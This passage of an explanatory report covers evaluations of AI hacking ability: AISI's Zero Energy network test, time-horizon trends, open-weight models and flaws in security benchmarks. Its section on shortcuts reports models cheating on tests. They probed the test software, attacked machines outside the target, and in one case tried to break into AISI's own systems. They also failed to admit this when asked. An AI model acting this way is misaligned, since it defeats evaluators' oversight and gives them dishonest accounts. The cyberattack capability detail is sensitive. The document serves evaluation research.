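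A network with no planted route ought to test whether a model can work out for itself where a weakness might be, as the Astra models had to do in Zero Energy. On a range with a built-in chain of flaws, a model can get a long way by recognising one familiar weakness after another.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about one time in twenty. But every run attacked the same network, so the runs give little evidence of how often the model would succeed on others. If one unusual weakness made Zero Energy solvable, the model might find it every time and still fail against a company without it.

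### What made Zero Energy easier than a real target

The most awkward limitation is an error in the test's router settings. AISI had meant the models to take over some outward-facing machines before they could reach the protected ones, but the error let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach internal services directly, including the *domain controllers*, the servers that run Active Directory.

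AISI called this starting point "assumed compromise", although the models still had no passwords. In the earlier example, the intruder could connect to the accounts department's servers without first taking over the complaints portal. The result is therefore evidence of how well the models can move through a network, but provides little evidence of how well they can break in from outside.

Real companies make mistakes with routers too. AISI's review missed this one, according to Diario TI, and a capable attacker would exploit a similar mistake in a real network. The result is therefore more relevant to companies with such a fault, but it doesn't show how the models would do against the network AISI intended to build. The next version will have stronger isolation, and AISI will test models from outside the network as well as inside.

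Several other conditions favoured the models:

- AISI switched off the models' safeguards. A criminal would have to get around them or obtain a model without them.
- Nobody was watching the network. It had automated protection, but no security team or AI system investigated alerts or shut the intruder out.
- A Windows feature called Credential Guard was off. It keeps certain login secrets in an isolated part of the machine, where even an intruder who controls Windows has trouble reading them. AISI disabled it, along with related protections, because they didn't work well on machines that were themselves simulated inside other machines.
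- The software had only the patches available before September 2026. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a company with up-to-date systems would have fixed some flaws that were still open in the test.

Zero Energy's most important limitation is probably its lack of defenders. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted nearly two days. In that time, an employee might disconnect a suspicious machine or reset a stolen password, and the model would have to find another way. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would have given a security team more than five hours to notice the attack. The test doesn't show whether either model could avoid detection or recover after losing access.

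It's less clear how the network's unusual make-up affected the result. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas AISI says most organisations rely on cloud services, including for logins. Cloud services might block some of the routes the models used, but they can also have other weaknesses. The network had no real users, so the models couldn't trick an employee. It also had none of the neglected old systems that real companies often have, which can give an intruder an easy route.

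Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He discussed the results in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which urges organisations to reassess their risks. Help Net Security reports that he said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. He also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably get into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

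The evidence seems to support both judgements. A network with weaker settings and nobody monitoring it could well be an easier target than Zero Energy. A company with up-to-date machines and a good security team would be a harder one, and the test provides much less evidence about how AI systems would do against it.

### Why AISI calls the result a floor

Despite these limits, AISI said its findings should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The statement and the limits are mostly compatible, because AISI was describing how capable the models are, while most of the limits concern how difficult the network was.

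When a model passes a test every time, we can't tell how much harder a test it could have passed. AISI also noted that the models might have done better with a bigger token budget, guidance from a human expert, or better *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. AISI's earlier experiments with token budgets make it especially plausible that a bigger budget would help.

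AISI's other reason was new behaviour that led it to believe the models could probably do more than it had reported. That judgement is reasonable but harder to check than a count of successful runs. AISI's record gives some reason to take it seriously, since its recent errors had been underestimates. Engadget reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy.

But a minimum level of skill doesn't guarantee a minimum success rate against real companies. Even a model more capable than AISI's tests showed could fail because somebody noticed it and disconnected the machine it was using.

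The result also supports the part of OpenAI's "Critical" rating that concerns whole attacks on hardened targets, and does so better than any single exploit could. Both Astra models received only a goal, and both came up with methods that AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. But the router error removed the intended start of the attack, and the network was only partly hardened because Credential Guard was off and it had older patches.

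### Results on other networks

AISI has only a few ranges, and the same model can do much better on one network than on another. Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with a total of 156 internal machines. The best was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. It completed 31.7% of the tasks that follow the first break-in, such as gaining wider privileges and moving to other machines.

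In these tests the agent received only the address of its entry point. Liu and colleagues also tried giving it more help, including the layout of the network and its specific vulnerabilities. With concrete hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 46.3%. Not knowing where to go was therefore part of the difficulty, but the model still failed more than half the tasks even with much of the information it needed. It also had to carry out the steps and keep going after something went wrong.

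Liu and colleagues separately tested whether the systems could find and exploit 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, the kind of public-facing software that intruders often use to get in. Given only each application's address, GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of the vulnerabilities. This result is relevant to Zero Energy, where the models could skip the outer machines. An attacker may need only one vulnerability to get in, so the score doesn't mean that 84% of such companies would be safe.

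The systems often missed hidden parts of the web applications and gave different results from one run to the next. Some touched honeypots or left other signs that would warn a defender. They also had some surprising successes, such as altering their attack programs to get past a machine's defences. They discovered a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, that let an attacker write files where they shouldn't be able to. Liu and colleagues concluded that current systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. But they tested GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries, and Zero Energy suggests that their conclusion may already be out of date for the Astra models, at least on networks without defenders.

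Other researchers had found ranges much easier. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario, and took full control of professional training networks with more than 20 machines. The researchers argued that even a complicated range will become steadily easier to attack if nothing actively defends it, and proposed adding an AI defender that improves along with the attacker. The gap between their results and those of Liu and colleagues suggests that no single range can be assumed to be typical, although some of the gap may come from the two groups using different agents.

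Irregular's CyScenarioBench gives a more direct comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It consists of 10 long attack scenarios in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. Irregular reports an average success rate of 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the 10 scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

The two models were much closer on Irregular's short tasks in simulated networks, where Sol succeeded 94% of the time and Astra 100%. A model with a 94% chance of succeeding at each step would complete 21 independent steps 27% of the time, which happens to match Sol's score on the long scenarios.

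Astra never failed a short task, so by this arithmetic it should never have failed a long scenario, but it failed about four in ten attempts at them. The short tasks evidently leave out some of what makes a long attack difficult. For example, the short tasks specify what to do next, whereas in a long attack the model has to decide that for itself.

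## How fast the skill is growing, and why

In early 2023, the best AI models could complete security tasks that take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they could complete tasks that take an expert more than an hour. These figures, from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, are *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%.

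### How researchers calculate a time horizon

AISI gives each of its security tasks a human completion time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all of them and measures how the success rate changes as the tasks get longer.

The method comes from METR, a research non-profit, and fits a curve in which success falls with the logarithm of the human time. Going from one hour to two therefore counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty. One way to write the curve is

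P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and k controls how steeply success falls. When t equals h, P is one half.

If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and k is 1, it would succeed at 20% of four-hour tasks, 67% of half-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. A headline could therefore correctly report this model's horizon as either an hour or 15 minutes.

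AISI mostly uses the 80% version. For example, it estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's test.

The horizon measures how long tasks take human experts, not how long the model works. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, although AISI said an expert could spend about 12 hours on it. A model with a 16-minute horizon also can't do everything an expert does in 16 minutes. Models fail at some tasks that take people little time, and easily finish others that people find hard.

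### Doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for security tasks was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first *reasoning models* appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer.

A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. The table also includes a separate study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, and AISI's calculation from METR's results on software engineering.

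| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, security tasks, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, security tasks, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

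In two years, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about two hours at the November rate and about nine hours at the February rate. AISI warns that its curve describes past models and isn't a forecast.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either of AISI's trends predicted. In May 2026, AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

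Part of the problem was that AISI had run out of hard tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the limit on tokens. To measure a model's horizon, researchers need tasks long enough that the model starts to fail. If it passes nearly all of them, researchers can't tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

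The models did this well even though AISI allowed them only 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network used 29 times as many. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* shows the size of this effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. That gain equals about ten months of progress on the study's trend. Some of it may have come from getting a second try, since the researchers reran only the failures.

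AISI's estimates also depend on a small number of models, but no single model is responsible for the trend. Leaving out any one model changes the 4.7-month figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Tests that don't rely on estimates of human time also show rapid progress, so it isn't just an artefact of those estimates. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack scenarios, at the end of 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%. Scores on a test like this can jump once models become just good enough to finish the scenarios, so they don't give a steady growth rate.

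### Reasons to expect unusual skill

Several features of hacking seem to suit AI systems particularly well.

One reason is that programs are text, and developers have published an enormous amount of code for models to learn from. Tom's Hardware argues that a model good at writing code is equally good at spotting flaws in it, because nearly all exploits fall into a handful of categories and language models are built to recognise patterns. This is plausible for common mistakes, such as the missing length check in the museum kiosk. The argument is weaker for the online shop that shows customers other people's orders, because each line of its code may look normal and only someone who knows what the shop meant to allow can see the flaw. Recognising a flaw is also much easier than exploiting it. In ExploitBench, most models could trigger a crash but get no further.

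Another advantage is that a computer can check whether an attack worked. This helps during an attack, and it may help even more in training. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it to make the successful approaches more likely. Having a person grade every attempt would be slow and expensive, but a program can grade millions of them by checking whether the model captured the flag.

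A developer can also run many copies of a model, and none of them gets tired. In the Linux run, agents read nearly three million lines of code within 12 hours. A person reading one line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than 190 working days, and would have trouble reading the last thousand lines as carefully as the first.

Running more copies of a model helps less when they all fail for the same reason. If ten copies each had an independent 20% chance of breaking into a network, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. But copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge, so if one fails at a task, the others may too. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, so there is little reason to think another dozen copies would have succeeded.

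Finally, an attacker may need only one flaw that everyone else overlooked. Suppose a program has 50 exploitable flaws and a model has a 5% chance of noticing each one. If an attacker runs the model once, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one flaw. A defender's single run will find two or three on average, leaving more than 45 open. Even an unreliable flaw-finder is therefore useful to attackers. The example assumes that any one flaw is enough, but attacking a modern browser or phone usually requires several that work together.

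Schneier grouped the advantages of computers under speed, scale and scope, and his later writing adds sophistication. His example of speed is stock trading, which became something different once machines could do it faster than any person. Scale means doing the same thing many times, as with a free online service that helped overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets. Scope means that a new trick may work in many places at once, because computers are everywhere.

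The idea behind sophistication appears in Schneier's 2021 essay, where he expected AI systems to consider more kinds of solution than people do, including ones too complicated for a person to keep in mind. He compared this to a move that the program AlphaGo made against a champion at the board game Go in 2016, which no human would have chosen. The symmetry that Mythos found in HAWK and the ten unfamiliar techniques in the Linux exploits are closer to real examples than that analogy was, although they are a few successes selected from a great deal of work.

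### What could hold the skill back

Schneier also explained why AI might find some kinds of hacking hard. Before an AI can improve at something, he wrote, people have to express the rules in a form a computer can understand, set a goal and provide feedback. This is easy in Go, but he contrasted it with ice hockey, where a player first curved the blade of a stick, making shots faster and more accurate but the game more dangerous. To think of curving the blade, an AI would have needed to understand the players' bodies and the physics of the puck.

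Writing an exploit resembles Go because the code defines the rules and the attempt either works or doesn't. Feedback is slower when the task is to stay hidden in a network for three months. An intruder who sets off a silent alarm may learn nothing from the mistake until somebody cuts off their access. Developers can build alarms into a simulated network and train a model to avoid them, but the model may learn to avoid only those alarms.

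Schneier expected this kind of ambiguity to protect many systems in the near term. But he was thinking of the specialised AI of 2021, and current models cope much better with loosely defined work. In Zero Energy, the models were given a goal and had to devise their own experiments to find out whether they were making progress.

A second obstacle is that some systems have little or no public documentation. A water company might depend on a controller whose maker closed 20 years ago and whose only manual is in a filing cabinet, so a model can't have read about it. This obstacle looks weaker than it once did, since Astra worked out most of the unpublished programs in SRE-Bench without their source code. But it had a copy of each program to study. An attacker who can reach the controller only over a network may have to experiment on the real one, where a mistake could shut down a pump and bring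 an engineer to investigate.

Some useful knowledge isn't in any text. A company's staff may know that the night shift ignores a certain alarm, or that the finance director approves any invoice marked urgent. An intruder can learn some of this from internal email, but only after getting in.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) combines more than 10,000 test items, including factual questions, capture-the-flag puzzles and exercises on simulated networks. Its main finding is that a model that knows about security can't necessarily carry out attacks or defend against them.

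Models that answered security questions well were not also good attackers, which weakens the argument that models learned to hack by reading the large amount of text about it. Practice on tasks that can be checked automatically seems to explain the recent gains better, but AI companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to be sure.

### Does hacking outrun other abilities?

AISI has suggested that hacking skill may be a by-product of general progress in AI. According to Digital Watch's account of AISI's GPT-5.5 evaluation, if the skill comes from broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases could follow quickly, because AI companies are working hard on all three. The Decoder presents the by-product explanation as AISI's conclusion, while Digital Watch presents it as a possibility.

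The explanation fits what happened in spring 2026. On AISI's expert-level security tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Two companies made similar gains at about the same time, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the gains depended on a secret method for teaching one model to hack.

AI systems also don't seem to be improving faster at hacking than at ordinary software work. AISI's fit to METR's software tasks gives a time horizon that doubles every 4.2 months, compared with 4.7 months for security tasks. The gap is small enough to be noise, since leaving out a single model can bring the security figure down to 4.1 months.

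These estimates predate most of the jump from Mythos and GPT-5.5. AISI found that adding Mythos to the METR data shortens the software doubling time only slightly, to 4.0 months, but one more model rarely changes the slope of a long series much. Hacking could have improved faster than coding in 2026 without these estimates showing it.

Growth rates also don't show which skill started from a higher level. The best evidence on that is from mid-2025, when AISI found that models could complete more than 40% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour. They could complete security tasks that take a person slightly over an hour about half the time. The two sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable, but these results don't suggest that the models were much better at hacking than at programming.

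Models reached expert level in some fields earlier than in hacking. They outscored biologists with PhDs on AISI's open-ended biology questions in early 2024, but AISI first saw a model complete an expert-level security task in 2025. Answering questions is easier than carrying out an attack, so this doesn't show that models are better at biology than at hacking.

The evidence so far suggests that AI systems have become better at hacking as they have become better at coding and reasoning. This would make the skill harder to limit, because a company that sells a coding assistant has to train it to program, even if it leaves hacking exercises out of the training.

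### What specialised training adds

Models with extra security training offer another way to test whether hacking skill is a by-product of general ability. If it mostly is, the extra training should improve hacking less than moving to a better general model does.

OpenAI's results suggest that general improvements to its models have raised their hacking skill more than specialising them has. On ExploitGym, the general-purpose model Astra scored about 12 percentage points more than its general-purpose predecessor. GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model built from Astra, scored about six points more than Astra. In the previous generation, the specialised version was less than two points ahead of the general one.

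The comparison is rough because the scores come from different OpenAI reports and the test has changed. Extra training may also matter more for other work, such as searching the Linux kernel. OpenAI's announcement, which Mediafax reproduces, calls GPT-6 Cyber "a major advance in security research" but doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the underlying model.

A general-purpose model may also have been trained on many security tasks, so Astra's success doesn't prove that hacking skill appears without specific training. To find out, a company would have to train two versions of the same model, one with security tasks and one without, and compare them.

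### How soon the skill spreads

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it privately. A new level of hacking skill therefore becomes available to everyone roughly when open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding an older closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

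| Open-weight model | Individual security tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The lower right-hand entry falls outside AISI's headline range. DeepSeek did worse on the simulated company network than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best of its time. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether the open-weight models stalled there because they lacked hacking skill or because they struggled to stay on track during a long task.

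*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts the lag of an earlier model, GLM-5, at 5.7 months, which is within AISI's range. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites a gap of four to eight months for open models' abilities in general. Hacking skill seems to reach open models about as fast as other abilities do, as we would expect if it were a by-product of general progress.

If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can. That ratio would grow if closed models improved faster, even if the lag stayed the same. AISI's comparison models were all older than Mythos and GPT-5.5, and AISI said its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump those two made.

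Later models have closed part of the gap. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. If the simulation was The Last Ones, Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out roughly half a year earlier. Irregular thinks Kimi K3 is further behind the closed models in working reliably over a long attack and recovering from setbacks than in basic security knowledge.

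Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Z.ai considered its next model, GLM-5.3, so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Irregular later found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though it trailed the leading models. Astra had completed nine of the ten scenarios in Irregular's September tests.

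A test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, made the gap look smaller still. Vals built two simulated attacks, according to Mediafax's summary of a November 2026 WIRED report. In one, the model had to enter a company's network through its public website. In the other, it had to break into one company to reach another.

| | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both tests | 81% | 73% |
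| Objectives met in the two-company test | 27 of 31 | 21 of 31 |
| Cost of one attempt | $17 to $46 | $2 to $3 |

OpenAI offers its model only to approved partners, while DeepSeek's is open-weight. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* confirms that the percentages are averages of the two tests. If both tests count equally, OpenAI's model would have scored about 75% on the single-company test and DeepSeek about 78%. With only two simulated environments, that three-point lead means little. DeepSeek therefore kept up on the simpler attack but fell behind on the longer one, the same pattern Irregular saw in Kimi K3.

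The difference in cost may be more important. For the price of one attempt with OpenAI's model, an attacker could make six to 23 attempts with DeepSeek. AISI found an even larger difference on tasks that both models always solved, where DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, pointed out that low prices also help companies test their own systems.

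An open-weight model has come first in a test of finding flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a comparison by the security company A Security, which planted 14 flaws in each of its test environments and gave the models leads to follow. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86%, and the other closed models found fewer. DeepSeek's lead over the next two was a single flaw, 13 against 12. The test shows that open-weight models can be excellent at following up leads in web applications, but not that they can plan a whole attack.

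Better scaffolding might make up for some of the open-weight models' weakness on long attacks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports on a ranking of 18 models by Booz Allen, a US consulting firm. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13 points, compared with 80 for Mythos, but it rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen gave it scaffolding built for attacks. The firm hasn't tested open-weight models with optimised scaffolding, but it said its results strongly suggest that fully capable combinations of the two already exist.

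## What the tests leave out

Most of the evidence so far consists of test scores, which can overstate or understate what a model could do to a real company. A single test can have flaws of both kinds. For example, a simulated network is too easy to attack if nobody is watching it, but a tight limit on how long the model may work makes the same attack too hard.

### Solvable puzzles and absent defenders

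People who build a hacking test usually make sure it has a solution. That gives the model a reason to keep looking when a real attacker, who can't be sure a way in exists, might give up. Irregular's FrontierCyber and AISI's Zero Energy are exceptions, because nobody planted a way in.

Most tests also don't require a model to avoid detection. It can try hundreds of passwords, or crash a server and start again, without being disconnected. In April 2026 AISI said it planned to use simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but Zero Energy still had nobody to respond to an alert.

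Irregular does test *evasion*, or avoiding detection, and its results suggest that this doesn't necessarily improve along with other hacking skills. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose substantially on exploitation tasks and more than doubled on long attack scenarios. On evasion tasks it went from 51% to 52%, which Irregular calls essentially unchanged.

Irregular has only 22 short tasks across three categories, so the evasion scores probably come from just a handful of tasks. Still, evasion could plausibly lag behind other skills, because a model in training gets no feedback when it sets off a silent alarm.

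Astra's average success rate on Irregular's evasion tasks was 52%. If it had the same chance at each of three detection points, it would get past all three unnoticed about one time in seven, even if every exploit worked. But an intruder who sets off an alarm can still succeed if nobody reacts in time, so a weakness at evasion protects only companies that act on their alerts.

### Answers the model already knew

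OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with new flaws because Astra might have read about the old ones. The same problem affects capture-the-flag puzzles, since players often publish their solutions after a competition.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study called CTFusion that measured the effect of published solutions. AI agents solved 14.4% of the puzzles in a widely reused collection but only 6.3% of those in live competitions, where no solutions existed yet. The live puzzles may simply have been harder. But in the same study, giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags it submitted came from published solutions.

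One remedy is to keep the puzzles secret. Irregular keeps its short tasks secret and designs them not to overlap with public ones, according to its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. But outsiders can't check whether secret tasks are fair.

### Shortcuts

A model can also get the flag by breaking the rules of the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI uses the word without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone.

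All five models that AISI tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat on some of its security tasks without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the internet for a solution, some attacked a machine that wasn't the target, and some probed the software running the test for the answer. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones.

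In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, so that nobody could solve it. The model tried to get into AISI's own systems by writing a program and running it on an outside internet service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

AISI found these attempts by having another AI model read the records. That model may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. When asked, the models that cheated didn't reliably admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

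These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't mean AISI's published scores are 8% to 14% too high. AISI also checks the records by hand before it publishes a score, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its results. According to AISI, however, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

How much a shortcut should count against a model is also debatable. A criminal has no rules to follow, and one who found a company's password on a public website would use it. A model that attacks the computer running its test also shows some hacking skill, though not the skill the test was meant to measure. But a model that finds a file containing the test's answer has shown nothing about its chances against a real company, which would have no such file.

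### How agents got their flags

Milner and colleagues examined what agents did before producing a correct flag. They ran six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 240 puzzles from four well-known collections. The 1,435 attempts produced 1,056 correct flags. Two AI judges then reviewed each attempt step by step to see where the flag first appeared and whether the agent had carried out an attack before that.

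| How the agent got the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack | 72.9% |
| It worked the flag out by reasoning, and people confirmed this | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

In the last group, about one flag in six, agents obtained the flag without showing the skill the puzzle was supposed to test. In 151 of these cases, a fault in the puzzle left the flag where the agent could simply read it. Few cases involved cheating or luck. In 17, the agent remembered the flag or looked it up, and the researchers identified only one lucky guess.

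In one attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't reach the website to download a program it needed. It called the puzzle "well-known" and gave the correct flag anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to its target, so it found the competition organisers' published solution and copied the flag. A test that checks only the flag would count both as successful attacks.

When the researchers counted only flags that followed an actual attack, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. This standard is rather strict because it also excludes flags the models had correctly worked out. The models' ranking also changed, so small differences on a leaderboard of such puzzles don't mean much.

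The share of flags with neither an attack nor sound reasoning behind them was 8.6% in a collection called CTFTiny but 31.0% in Cybench, which AI companies have often used. Security researchers rechecked 92 of the judges' cases and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7% of the verdicts that one had not.

These corrections matter most for the older puzzle collections. They don't cast doubt on a zero-day that the product's maker has confirmed, or on a working exploit on a machine where the grading program hides a new random number each time.

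### What keeps scores too low

Milner and colleagues stopped any attempt that reached $3 and counted it as a failure. A successful exploit by GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym cost about $23 on average, so a test with a $3 limit could miss much of what a model can do.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why limits like this distort results. The longer a task takes a human expert, the more tokens a model needs for it, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. No model has finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that every model failed, including those that usually succeed with a larger budget. The Decoder reports that some individual AISI security tasks needed 50 million tokens. Because newer models gain more from larger budgets, a low limit can also make progress look slower than it is.

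Poor tools have a similar effect. In an experiment Anthropic described, earlier models attacked ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Without special tools, none completed an attack, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 stole even a single file. The models did far better with a toolkit called Incalmo. But its makers had designed parts of it with these networks in mind, so that result may overstate the models' ability. AISI uses only simple scaffolding when it measures time horizons, and says this lowers the models' success rates.

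Some tests include tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws in their test allow code execution, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If the true share is 65%, Mythos Preview's score of 17% means it succeeded on 27% of the flaws it could have exploited.

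Safeguards also lower scores, so AISI and OpenAI switch them off when they want to measure a model's skill. A test with safeguards on is more useful for predicting what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.

Finally, most tests have the model work alone. An expert working with it could tell it that an approach would not work, or notice that it had misread an error message. Measuring how much a model could help a human attacker requires a different kind of experiment, and Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure this for the Astra models.

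### The RAND trial

AISI commissioned RAND, a US research organisation, to run the largest randomised experiment of this kind described here. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to AI models, so a difference in results should reflect the AI and not, say, keener participants choosing to use it.

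There were three groups of tasks:

- network operations, which means working through connected machines;
- exploiting an operating system;
- finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Each formed a chain of steps leading to a complete attack. The researchers compared novices with technical participants, some of whom had a security background.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
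| Gain from AI in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who finished, with AI compared with without | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Overall, the differences in completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. The trial therefore didn't show that AI helps people carry out complete attacks.

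The trial didn't show that AI is no help either, because a trial of this size can easily miss a useful effect. Suppose half the participants were novices, with 39 in each group, and 50% of the novices with AI finished, compared with 32% of those without. Luck alone would produce a gap of at least 18 points about one time in ten. The results on the harder chains are even less informative because almost everyone failed, and a test on which everyone scores zero can't detect a small benefit.

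The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seemed to give people enough basic skill or confidence to get started. Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of them had to ask at least three more times.

The trial's biggest limitation today is that its models are old. The participants used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these came out in 2025, before the jump that AISI saw with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The participants also used the models as chatbots, so they had to understand each suggestion and carry it out themselves.

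A smaller experiment did find a clear benefit, perhaps because it counted steps and not just complete attacks. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, some with AI-written code and others with only the internet. (A "script kiddie" is an unskilled attacker who depends on other people's programs.) Attempts with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). This fits RAND's finding that AI helps people get started.

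Beginners may not always gain the most from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams benefited a great deal from the agents, and less skilled teams much less. Hack The Box, the company that ran the contest, suggests that beginners can't always check an agent's work or direct it. In its figures, AI-assisted teams had their largest advantage on puzzles of medium difficulty. The best team without AI solved all 36 puzzles, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. But teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

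### Why helping people and working alone are different

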